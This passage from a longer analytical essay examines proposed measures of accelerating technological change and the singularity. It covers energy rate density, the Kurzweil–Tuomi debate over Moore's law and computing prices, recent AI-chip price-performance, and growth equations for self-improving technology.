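| Earth's geosphere | 4 | 0.0075 | 190 million years |
| Plants | 3 | 0.09 | 280 million years |
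| Animals | 0.5 | 4 | 460 million years |
| Human society | 0 | 50 | 140 million years |

*A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson, 2012) gives an energy flow of 15 watts per kilogram for the human brain, about 100 for a car and 2,700 for a jumbo jet.

The figure for society comes from a total energy use of 18 trillion watts and a population of 7 billion, or 2,570 watts per person. Dividing by an average body mass of about 50 kilograms gives 51 watts per kilogram. The calculation includes the fuel that people burn in cars and power stations, but leaves out the mass of the cars and power stations. Chaisson excludes this mass because he considers the flow of energy through the human social network to be what matters. Yet when he measures a car, he counts its full 1.6 tonnes. If he included 29 tonnes of buildings, roads and machines per person, society would score no higher than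 plants, and the real mass is probably larger.

### Whether the values converge on a date

Energy rate density has risen much faster in human history than before it. Chaisson estimates 2 watts per kilogram for the australopithecines of 3 million years ago, 4 for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago and 10 for the first farmers. The doubling time was therefore about 2.7 million years from the australopithecines to the hunter-gatherers, about 220,000 years from the hunter-gatherers to the first farmers, and about 4,300 years from the first farmers to today's world average.

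His list also shows a fourfold rise in the last two centuries, from 50 for "industrialists" to 200 for "technologists", but this step compares two places rather than two dates, because 50 is today's world average and 200 is today's figure for the United States. The same paper also puts the world average at about 50 in 1970, so by its figures the energy rate density of human society had not risen for some forty years.

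Sandberg observed that Chaisson's data show a general rise, which human technology made steeper, but no steady convergence on a singularity in the near future. The doubling times in the table support him, because they lengthened between the formation of the Earth and the first animals. Under hyperbolic growth, they would shrink at every step.

Chaisson does not claim such a convergence. He thinks a technological singularity is near, but by "singularity" he means one of many major evolutionary milestones, such as the origin of life. He considers his data too inaccurate to show whether machines will supplant people. He says that society and machines together are accelerating faster than exponentially, although each may be slowing on its own. His evidence is a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. He takes its straight lines to mean exponential growth, but on such axes they mean a power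 law. Because the graph measures time back from the present, any straight line that rises towards the present implies an infinite value today, whatever the data.

### Efficient chips and other difficult cases

The physician Solis (2023), in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, collected cases from Chaisson's 2001 book in which the metric seems to rank things in the wrong order of complexity. The soil bacterium Azotobacter can reach 1,000 watts per kilogram and *E. coli* 100, which puts both above human society. A Pentium II chip, at 10 million watts per kilogram, is far above the brain. Chaisson's later figures also put the dying Sun, about seven billion years from now, at 0.2 watts per kilogram, twice the value for the average plant.

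The measure also ranks human activities strangely. Chaisson gives 5 watts per kilogram for playing the violin and 20 for cycling, and attributes part of the difference to the complexity of balancing a moving bicycle. Solis replies that cycling takes more energy mainly because it uses the large muscles of the legs. In a comment printed with Chaisson's 2012 chapter, Modis called the measure the best attempt at quantifying complexity he had seen, but said nobody would accept that a jet engine is 1,000 times more complex than a mammal.

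Solis also finds the argument circular. Researchers have proposed more than 40 other measures of complexity, and Chaisson does not check his own measure against them. When the chip scored higher than the brain, he concluded that the chip was more complex, though not more sentient. An independent measure might have shown that the score was wrong.

Efficiency is the most serious difficulty for energy rate density as a measure of technological progress. Chaisson's figures include energy wasted as heat. If engineers halve the power a chip needs for the same work without changing its mass, its energy rate density also halves. LePoire makes the same objection in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, citing the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. He considers high energy flow necessary but not sufficient for complexity.

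Chaisson answers that although each new generation of transistors used less power, miniaturisation packed them so tightly that the energy flow per gram still rose. He supports this with computers he had used himself, plus the ENIAC of the 1940s:

| Computer | Power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1940s | 50 kW | 6.4 |
| UNIVAC, 1950s | 125 kW | 9.5 |
| Cray-1 (one cabinet), 1970s | 22 kW | 32 |
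| Desktop, 1990 | 250 W | 20 |
| MacBook, about 2010 | 60 W | 28 |

He writes that this growth parallels Moore's law and may explain it. But the values rose only about fourfold, and the highest is from the 1970s. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about ten-billion-fold in fifty years. Miniaturisation may have raised the figure for chips alone, but then the result depends on whether one measures the chip or the whole computer, since the Pentium chip's value is about 350,000 times the laptop's.

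More generally, Chaisson argues that his values are typical, that outliers are inevitable and that the trend matters more than the exact numbers. For the bacteria, he notes that Azotobacter becomes a dormant spore in harsh conditions, and that very small organisms have a large surface for their volume. Solis replies that *E. coli* forms no spores. Chaisson also argues that each kind of system has an optimum range, with too little energy starving it and too much destroying it. That is reasonable, but unless someone specifies the range in advance, it can be used to explain away any value that doesn't fit the trend.

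The broad ranking of stars, plants and animals may well hold despite these objections, because their typical values are so far apart. But a singularity metric has to detect changes over decades, and this one barely registered the improvement in computers.

### Smart's measure of resources per computation

John Smart, who organised the Accelerating Change conferences, proposed looking at the physical resources a computation uses. *Understanding the Singularity* (Chou 2003) records notes from a talk Smart gave at Stanford four months before the first conference. Smart said that computation keeps using less time, space, matter and energy, a trend he called MEST compression and later STEM compression. The blog web3.lu summarises his view this way: the most complex systems of any period use progressively less of all four to create the next level of complexity. Smart's sequence of these systems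 runs from galaxies, stars and planets through cells, nervous systems and human culture to computers.

Smart used Chaisson's values as support, but the two measures can move in opposite directions. If E is the energy that a machine needs for one computation, T the time it takes and M the machine's mass, then

energy rate density = E/(T × M)

If a new machine halves energy (E), time (T) and mass (M), its energy rate density doubles, and Smart and Chaisson would both see progress. If it halves T and M but cuts E to an eighth, its energy rate density halves, even though the machine is better on all three measures.

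Chaisson considers the MacBook virtually equal to early supercomputers in capability and speed. One cabinet of the Cray-1 drew 22,000 watts and, by his figures, weighed about 700 kilograms, while the MacBook draws 60 watts and weighs 2.2 kilograms. For the same computing speed, energy use fell by a factor of about 370 and mass by about 310. Smart's measure records both improvements, but they almost cancel out in Chaisson's ratio of power to mass, which falls slightly.

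This is a partial test because it covers only one kind of machine. To test the whole proposal, someone would have to define a standard computation that cells, brains and computers all perform, then measure the time, volume, energy and mass each needs. They would also have to set a rule beforehand for deciding which system is leading. Defining the computation is probably the hardest part, because it isn't clear what, if anything, a galaxy or a planet computes.

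Chou's notes contain no such measurements. According to the notes, Smart ended by asking his audience what they would measure to tell whether global computation was on an S-curve or a J-curve. He gave his own singularity date, about 2060, with a list of ever shorter historical eras but no data on computation. In the book chapter *Evo Devo Universe?*, Smart (2009) describes his wider theory as "speculative philosophy and systems theory".

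He also told the Stanford audience that everything has limits except computation, but the energy efficiency of ordinary computers does have a limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum called Landauer's limit. Only a computer that avoided erasing information could use less, so the energy conventional computers need per operation must eventually stop falling.

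### Aunger's energy transitions

Researchers can also use energy to choose milestones. In *A rigorous periodization of 'big' history* (2007), Robert Aunger of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine criticises earlier researchers for starting from a mathematical pattern and picking events to fit it. He wanted to identify the events first. He accepted a transition only if it had a new way of capturing or using energy, a new form of organisation and a new means of control. In the steam transition, for example, these were the steam engine, the nation-state and corporation, and networks of canals, roads and railways.

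He found 16 transitions, from the first atoms to nuclear power. For each, he estimated the duration, from the energy innovation to stable control, and the gap since the end of the previous transition. These are the last six:

| Transition | Began about | Gap before it (years) | Duration (years) | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 8000 BC | 20,000 | 5,000 | 8.5 |
| Machines, such as watermills | AD 1000 | 3,000 | 500 | 10 |
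| Steam | 1750 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Electricity | 1850 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Internal combustion engine | 1910 | 30 | 30 | 160 |
| Nuclear power | 1960 | 20 | 25 | 320 |

Two of Aunger's gaps do not match his own dates (the one before machines should be 4,000 years), but the overall trend holds. As in Korotayev and LePoire's account, change slowed until life began, with gaps growing from 200 million to more than nine billion years, and then sped up. Aunger explains this by arguing that physical systems cannot pass on what they have developed, whereas living things inherit information through genes. Culture later added a second channel of inheritance and artefacts a third, and each made change faster.

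He nevertheless concludes that a singularity is implausible, because the length of transitions stabilised about a hundred years ago. People have to absorb each new technology, and he finds it hard to imagine social life changing infinitely fast.

The logic is sound if transitions can't overlap, since a century has room for no more than four transitions that each take at least 25 years. But the evidence for a minimum consists of three rounded durations, 30, 30 and 25 years, and the gaps between transitions were still shrinking. The social limit might also disappear if people were no longer the ones who had to adapt.

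His criterion leaves room for judgement too. An energy innovation counts as significant if it leads to a new, lasting and recognisably different form of organisation, but researchers can disagree about what is recognisably different. Chaisson, who also relies on energy flow, divides the same history into seven epochs. Aunger's later review of the field, *On Trends and Periods in Big History* (2024), found no agreement on the right set of periods, with proposals ranging from eight periods to 28.

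In 2007, Aunger forecast that the next transition would begin around 2010 and last 20 to 25 years. That start would come 25 years after the end of the nuclear transition, so the forecast already assumes that the gaps between transitions have stopped shrinking. By his definition, the transition must start with a new way of capturing or using energy. Cheap solar power might qualify, but AI alone would probably count as a new means of control instead.

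## Computing power per dollar: the Kurzweil–Tuomi debate of 2003

Half a century of progress in computers barely changed their energy rate density. The progress is much clearer in price-performance, the amount of computing that one dollar buys. Kurzweil relied heavily on this measure when he argued that technology advances exponentially or faster. The first Accelerating Change conference opened with a debate about his claims, and the press release that Emerson circulated named Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton as his opponents.

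Tuomi, who had spent 14 years at Nokia's research centre, had already set out most of his case in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). A second paper, in 2003, responded directly to Kurzweil's claims. At a time when many people were asking when Moore's law would end, Tuomi argued that it had "never accurately described developments in microelectronics". He said the law had several incompatible versions, that the data did not consistently fit any of them, and that the price of computing had fallen more slowly than people claimed.

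### The versions of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, was interested in how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. A chip with very few components wasted most of its packaging cost, and a chip with very many was usually faulty, so the cost per component was lowest somewhere in between. Moore put the best number at about 10 for 1962 and 50 for 1965. He observed that the number of components had doubled roughly every year since 1959, and predicted 65,000 on a chip by 1975.

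In 1975 Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years. He also switched, without saying so, from measuring the cheapest chips to measuring the most complex ones. Other people then changed the law further.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chips with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
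| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 32-fold |
| Popular version, 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | 102-fold |
| Popular version, 1990s | Processing power, or computing power at a fixed price | 18 months | 102-fold |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | Transistors on a microprocessor (near-term forecast) | 3 years | 10-fold |

Moore complained that he "never said 18 months." He recalled that a colleague at Intel, which he had co-founded, got the number by combining the two-year rule with rising clock speeds. The industry roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but used three years in its own forecasts. Over four decades, doubling every year gives a result about 100 million times larger than doubling every three years.

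The later versions also need extra assumptions. More transistors bring more processing power only if they do useful work. A faster processor makes a faster computer only if the memory, disks and software keep up, and buyers benefit only if manufacturers pass on the savings. Tuomi accepted that any of the later versions might be true even if Moore had never proposed it, so he tested them separately.

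### What the chip data showed

Moore's 1975 review seemed to confirm his original prediction, but its calculation relied on a chip with 64,000 components, which Tuomi concluded did not exist. The memory chip Moore used as his example stored only 16,384 bits. Moore calculated that chips had become 20 times larger since 1959 and that components were packed 32 times more densely, which together gave a 640-fold increase in components. He attributed the remaining hundredfold increase to "circuit and device cleverness".

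He was probably right, but the mistake changes the doubling time by two months at most. Growth from one component in 1959 to 65,000 in 1975 is 16 doublings in 16 years, or one every 12 months. A chip with 16,384 components would mean 14 doublings, or one every 14 months. If each bit needed a transistor and a capacitor, as on another memory chip of that year, the count would be about 32,000 and the doubling time 13 months.

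To test the later record, Tuomi fitted trend lines to the transistor counts of every Intel microprocessor model up to the late 1990s. He found that the counts had doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip appeared, and every 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Growth had slowed, and doubling took longer than 18 months in all three cases. If Intel had doubled its transistor counts every 18 months from its first microprocessor in 1971, which had 2,250, its chips of 2000 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors, whereas that year's Pentium 4 had 42 million.

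The same two chips fit Moore's 1975 version very well. Going from 2,250 to 42 million transistors takes 14.2 doublings, or one every 24 or 25 months for 29 years. So Tuomi refuted the popular 18-month rule, but his claim that Moore's law "never was valid" goes too far. His trend lines give slower rates partly because they include every variant on sale, and Intel released 18 variants of the Pentium II alone. In the middle period, the particular chips he mentions went from 275,000 transistors in 1988 to 1.4 million at the end of 1992, doubling about every two years.

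A better objection to the long-run figure is that most of the Pentium 4's transistors were cache, fast memory that earlier computers had kept on separate chips. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, then a couple of months later a version with 19 million, and the additional transistors were memory. Moving memory from one chip to another can make a computer faster, but it adds far less to the whole machine than the transistor count suggests.

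The date assigned to a chip is also partly a choice. 16-kilobit memory chips went on sale in 1976, but if shipments show when a chip was cheapest to make, the right date might be 1983. An analyst who can choose between the dates of launch, mass production and lowest cost can move a point several years along the graph, which makes it much easier to draw a straight line.

Processing power was harder still to measure. Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second rose about tenfold in the first ten years, then stayed flat for three and a half years after 1982. These ratings are a poor measure because one instruction can handle one bit or a thousand. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, is no better. Intel's 8088 needed 12 cycles for an average instruction, while chips around 2000 could carry out three or more instructions in one cycle, a 36-fold gain that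 clock speed doesn't measure.

### Hedonic prices

Economists avoid some of these difficulties by looking at what buyers pay. A hedonic price model treats a computer as a bundle of characteristics, such as speed and memory, and estimates how much each adds to the price. Tuomi illustrates this with two personal computers, one running at 60 megahertz and the other at 100. Suppose these were the prices:

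| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MHz computer | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 100 MHz computer | Not on sale | $2,000 |

The price of a new computer is $2,000 in both years, so by that measure nothing has changed. Megahertz per dollar has risen by 67 per cent, a rate at which it doubles in 16 months. The hedonic method uses this year's price difference, $500, as the value of the extra speed. Without that speed, the new $2,000 machine would cost $1,500, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 25 per cent. At that rate it halves in 29 months.

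Both calculations are correct. They differ because buyers pay only a third more for a machine that is two-thirds faster. Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and Tuomi comes from this gap between the amount of computing and its market value.

In the hedonic method, economists run a regression on data from hundreds of computers to separate the effects of speed, memory, disk size and brand on price. The price change that remains is the quality-adjusted one. The matched-model index instead follows the prices of identical machines from one year to the next. For computer processors from 1972 to 1984, one study found that prices fell 19 per cent a year by the hedonic method but only 8.5 per cent by the matched-model index, presumably because the index misses the gains that arrive with a new machine.

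Tuomi reviewed price studies going back to the 1950s. Most found that the quality-adjusted prices of mainframes, and later of personal computers, had fallen by 20 to 30 per cent a year. A halving every 18 months requires a fall of 37 per cent a year. He therefore had good grounds for saying that the studies did not support the 18-month claim when it became popular.

### An error in the halving times

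Tuomi overstated his case when he converted these rates into halving times. He wrote that falls of 20 to 30 per cent a year would halve a price in 45 to 32 months, but the correct figures are about 37 and 23 months. His numbers match the time that something growing by 20 or 30 per cent a year takes to double. A price that falls by 20 per cent a year almost halves in three years, from 100 to 80, 64 and then 51.

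The error affects his latest evidence most. The desktop figures below come from the economist Ernst Berndt and his colleagues, and the fourth row comes from the economist Ariel Pakes.

| Product | Period | Fall in price per year | Halving time in Tuomi's paper | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
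| Desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers (Pakes) | 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |
| Microprocessors | 1985–1996 | 35% | – | 19 months |

By Berndt's estimates, desktop prices were falling faster at the end of the 1990s than the popular version of Moore's law predicts. Microprocessor prices fell almost as fast as the law predicts over a decade. Tuomi correctly took the changing rates as evidence against an exponential trend. But a halving time that shrinks from 42 months to 16 is also what one would expect from Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change.

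Pakes's estimate for almost the same years supports the opposite view. Two reputable methods gave halving times that differ by a factor of nearly three, so Tuomi's error does not undermine his broader conclusion that nobody knew how fast quality-adjusted prices had fallen.

Hedonic prices can also understate progress, because they reflect improvements in characteristics that buyers already value but not the gains from new uses. A computer became far more valuable when it could connect to the Internet, but comparing processor speeds would not show that. When notebooks arrived, extra memory could even be a drawback because it drained the battery.

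### Kurzweil's reply

In his written reply, Kurzweil gave separate rates for several quantities. For costs, the "doubling" is a halving.

| Quantity | Time per doubling | Improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Feature size | About 36 months | 10-fold |
| Cost per transistor | 1.6 years | 76-fold |
| Transistors shipped | 1.1 years | About 550-fold |
| Cost per transistor cycle | About 1 year | About 1,000-fold |

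The first rate is no faster than the one Tuomi reported. Moore's 1975 figures for component density also imply a doubling about every three years. The other rates are faster because each includes something more.

Cost per transistor also reflects larger chips, better factories and competition between manufacturers. Cost per transistor cycle divides the cost of a transistor by the number of cycles it runs each second. The number of times it halves per year is therefore the number of times cost per transistor halves plus the number of times clock speed doubles. If cost per transistor halves every 1.6 years and cost per transistor cycle halves every year, clock speed must double about every 2.7 years. This is plausible for the period, since desktop clock speeds in Tuomi's figures rose a little less than tenfold between 1986 and 1995.

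But counting transistor cycles overstates a chip's computing power. It treats every transistor as working in every cycle, although most of the transistors in a chip like the Pentium 4 are in memory cells that stay unchanged most of the time. Doubling both the number of transistors and the clock speed would quadruple the measured computing power, but few programs would run four times faster.

The number of transistors shipped is a different kind of measure, because it rises whenever people buy more chips, even if the chips don't improve. In Kurzweil's figures, the number sold grew by 88 per cent a year while the price of each fell by 35 per cent. Total spending on transistors therefore grew by about 22 per cent a year, so some of the increase in shipments came from a larger market.

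### A mainframe and a notebook

Kurzweil also compared a 1967 mainframe with a 2003 notebook computer. He estimated that price-performance had doubled about 22 times in those 36 years, or once every 20 months. Twenty-two doublings multiply price-performance by 4.2 million.

This result is robust because the interval is long. If Kurzweil had misstated the mainframe's price or the notebook's speed by a factor of two, he would have counted 21 or 23 doublings, and the doubling time would have changed by only about a month. The same error would change a five-year estimate far more.

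The hedonic studies give a much smaller total. A price that falls by 25 per cent a year for 36 years drops by a factor of about 32,000, and even 30 per cent a year gives only about 380,000. Errors in the data are unlikely to explain all the difference. A buyer in 2003 could get millions of times more computing per dollar than a buyer in 1967, but the four-millionth unit was worth much less to the buyer than the first.

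Comparing two machines gives only the average growth rate between them, so it can't show whether growth was steady, sped up or slowed down. The four rates in Kurzweil's reply have the same limitation, because each is a single constant. They are a good answer to the suggestion that exponential growth was an illusion, but they don't support his stronger claim that the rate of growth is rising.

### What each of them was counting

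In the factual part of the dispute, Tuomi was right that Moore never proposed an 18-month doubling and that Intel's transistor counts did not follow one, while Kurzweil was right that several important quantities had improved roughly exponentially for decades. Tuomi's error in the halving times made the evidence look more one-sided than it was.

Kurzweil and Tuomi mostly disagreed about what should count as progress. Kurzweil counted operations, which makes sense for predicting when a cheap machine will match a fixed amount of computing, such as the estimated capacity of the human brain. Tuomi cared about what people gained from computers, and he thought software had used up much of the extra power. He quoted Moore, who remembered that Windows 3.1 had worked well on his 60-megahertz computer, while many tasks took longer under Windows 95 on a machine with more than three times the clock speed.

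Kurzweil conceded that exponential gains in capacity can bring only linear gains in usefulness. Two years later, Vinge suggested something similar about hardware and software.

The concession weakens price-performance as a singularity metric. The trend can still help estimate when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but it can't show that technological change as a whole is accelerating unless someone also measures what the computing achieves.

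Tuomi also thought demand had driven the rapid improvement in chips, because new markets kept appearing just in time: calculators, then personal computers, then the Internet. He wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter". Computing had become a noticeable share of national economies, so he expected the industry's self-sustaining growth to end soon.

Later research makes the mechanism plausible. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production rises. The two performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. With Kurzweil's figures, Wright's law would mean that each doubling of production cut the cost of a transistor by 38 per cent. If growing production were the real cause, a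 stagnant market would slow the fall in costs. But Tuomi's forecast came too early, because AI has since become another huge market for chips.

### Testing for acceleration

Neither Kurzweil nor Tuomi had tested statistically whether growth was exponential or faster. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, at the Santa Fe Institute and MIT, did so in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011). They used six data series: storage, bandwidth and calculations per second, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five began in the nineteenth century. The series covered devices from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to supercomputers, and included only machines that set a new record.

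Their main model is the equation dX/dt = gX^φ in a different notation. When φ is above 1, the doubling time, calculated from the current growth rate, falls by a constant 0.69 × (φ − 1) years every year. With φ = 1.1, it falls by about 25 days a year, so a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years. With φ = 1.05, that would take 58 years.

In all six series, φ was statistically significantly above 1, so the researchers could reject a simple exponential in favour of faster growth. Tuomi had been right that the long-run trend was not a steady exponential, but over more than a century the growth rate had risen, as Kurzweil had argued.

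This result does not establish that a singularity is coming. The fitted equations become infinite on particular dates, but Nagy and colleagues found the margins of error "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". They also fitted two exponentials joined at a single break, which scored slightly better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series. Kurzweil's preferred curve, in which the growth rate rises exponentially, scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to show which curve was best, and curves that were similar over the past data diverged widely when extended a few decades ahead.

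The version with one break matters because it does not require continuing acceleration. In an earlier study comparing a century and a half of computing with calculation by hand, Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War, when electronics began to replace mechanical calculators. If progress was slow and steady before the break and fast and steady afterwards, a single smooth curve through both periods would bend upwards and wrongly suggest that the next decades must be faster still. But Nagy and colleagues caution that someone who allows one break has no good reason to rule out a second.

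### Computing per dollar since 2023

The best figures for recent years cover the chips that run AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought about 49 per cent more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. That means a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 per cent range from 1.4 to 2.3.

This is almost exactly the pace in Kurzweil's comparison of the mainframe and the notebook, where the doubling time is 1.6 years. The pace is about the same over a longer interval. Nvidia's GB300 chip costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times better, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance, a doubling roughly every 1.7 years. The machines are too different for a precise comparison, but exponential growth has clearly continued, and the doubling time shows no sign of shrinking.

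Progress over shorter periods was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. An analyst fitting a curve in mid-2024 would have found stagnation, but would have found an extraordinary acceleration using only data from the following 18 months.

The old measurement problems remain. AI chips can calculate at different levels of precision, and they run faster when each number uses fewer bits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations for consistency, which leaves out the less precise formats that newer chips often handle faster. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore scores the same as one that performs 200 trillion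 8-bit operations, even if the second is twice as fast at a task that needs only 8 bits. Both measures use peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs may not reach.

Prices reflect business decisions as well as engineering, as Tuomi had pointed out for personal computers. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's older H100. But Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. If Nvidia halved its prices, its chips' performance per dollar would double without any improvement in the chips.

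Software also still absorbs part of the gain, as Moore found with Windows. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that AI of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, but the cost of running the benchmark tests in its dataset stayed flat or rose because better results required larger models and more computing for each answer.

### Total computing capacity

Total AI computing capacity has grown much faster than price-performance, since buyers have also spent far more. Epoch AI's table of chip sales makes it possible to separate the two:

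| Change in chips sold | Spending | Performance per dollar | Total computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times |

In the first year, nearly all of the growth came from increased spending, and in the second, a little more than half came from better chips. Total computing power alone would not show this change.

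Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that by January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s and would draw more than 10 gigawatts of electricity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of about 1.5 million H100s.

The combined power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and might be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Total capacity is still growing very fast, but its doubling time has lengthened since 2023, whereas in hyperbolic growth it would shorten.

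Even the present pace depends on spending that can't keep rising this fast. The chips in Epoch AI's table cost about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. If spending continued to grow by 63 per cent a year, it would equal all of today's world output, roughly $115 trillion, in about 13 years. If spending grew by only 3 per cent a year, like the world economy, and price-performance continued to improve by 49 per cent a year, the computing power sold each year would double about every 19 months instead of every nine.

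## Equations for technology that improves itself

A curve fitted to past prices can show that computing improved ever faster, but it gives no reason to expect this to continue. Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff instead started from a mechanism in which better computers help to design the next ones. Their models can be written in a common notation, where W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Each model needs a rule for how V depends on W and a rule for how fast W grows.

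### Kurzweil's double exponential

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil begins with mild assumptions. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, which gives dW/dt = gW, or plain exponential growth. To get something faster, he adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, which grow exponentially at a rate k for reasons outside the model. Knowledge then grows in proportion to both speed and resources:

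dW/dt = gNW, with N = e^(kt)

If W starts at 1, the solution is

W = exp[(g/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is double exponential growth. Suppose knowledge initially grows at 2 per cent a year and resources double every 25 years. The growth rate is then 4 per cent after 25 years, 8 per cent after 50 and 32 per cent after 100. W reaches 8.7 in year 50 and about 50,000 in year 100, but is finite at every date.

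Kurzweil thought he saw this pattern in the data. By his count, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote. His fitted curve predicts that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, around 2023. It also predicts that price-performance would rise nearly 800-fold between 2016 and 2025. The price-performance of the Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's figures rose about 37-fold over that period.

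Sandberg sees no clear reason why the outside resources, N, should grow at their own steady pace if knowledge makes the economy richer. Kurzweil himself writes, a few lines before introducing N, that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow, but his model stays finite only because it leaves out this feedback. If N rose even with the tenth root of W, the equation would become dW/dt = gW^1.1, and W would reach infinity in year 500 with g = 0.02.

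### Moravec's computers that design computers

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let speed rise exponentially with knowledge:

V = e^W

Moravec's reason was that the gains from independent inventions multiply. If a better algorithm halves the work and a better circuit doubles the speed, together they give a fourfold gain. He measured everything in units that remove the constants, and he considered three kinds of researcher.

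With a fixed number of humans working unaided, knowledge grows steadily (dW/dt = 1) and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Because V = e^W, this means

dV/dt = V²

which is the hyperbolic equation with φ = 2. Moravec considered a mixture most realistic, with humans working at their old pace while computers contribute more and more. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, and

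V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

which becomes infinite at t = 0. The next table converts this solution into years, for a case in which humans alone would double computing speed every two years.

| Computers' contribution, compared with humans' | Speed-up of research | Time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | 13 years |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 7 years |
| Equal | 2 times | 2 years |
| 10 times | 11 times | 3 months |
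| 100 times | 101 times | 10 days |

Seven years before the end, the computers' help makes research only 10 per cent faster, which an observer with ordinary annual data could easily miss.

Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a growing store of it takes computing power. To his surprise, weaker rules still produced a singularity, even when V was the exponential of only the square root or fourth root of W. V = W² also produced one, though V = W did not. The squared rule needs no spectacular inventions. If the number of computers and the speed of each both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge.

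### The logarithm threshold

The border between finite and infinite growth therefore lies somewhere between W and W². Since every power above 1 gives a singularity, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for something that grows faster than X but more slowly than every such power, and tried the logarithm:

dX/dt = X(1 + ln X)

To solve this, let u = 1 + ln X. The growth rate of u is then simple, because du/dt is the percentage growth rate of X, which the equation sets equal to u. So du/dt = u, u = e^t, and

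X = exp(e^t − 1)

This growth is double exponential and never becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil derived the same equation, but the solution he printed, exp(e^t), solves a version without the 1. If the logarithmic factor is raised to a power p, the same substitution gives du/dt = u^p, which is the original growth equation applied to the logarithm of X. X therefore reaches infinity in finite time whenever p is above 1.

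The next table shows some cases, all starting from X = 1 with growth of 2 per cent a year.

| dX/dt | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02X | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 | Finite at every date |
| 0.02X(1 + ln X) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 595 | Finite at every date |
| 0.02X(1 + ln X)^1.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 | About 4,100 | Infinite at year 500 |
| 0.02X(1 + ln X)² | 2.7 | Infinite | – | Infinite at year 50 |

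Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for whether growth leads to a singularity. If dX/dt = f(X), a small gain dX takes time dX/f(X). Adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives the time until the singularity, provided the total is finite.

Counting doublings shows why the logarithm is the dividing line. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many take forever. Under X·log X, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of doublings so far, so the hundredth doubling takes about a hundredth as long as the first. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings still take forever. Squaring the logarithm changes the sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time.

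### Which case is realistic

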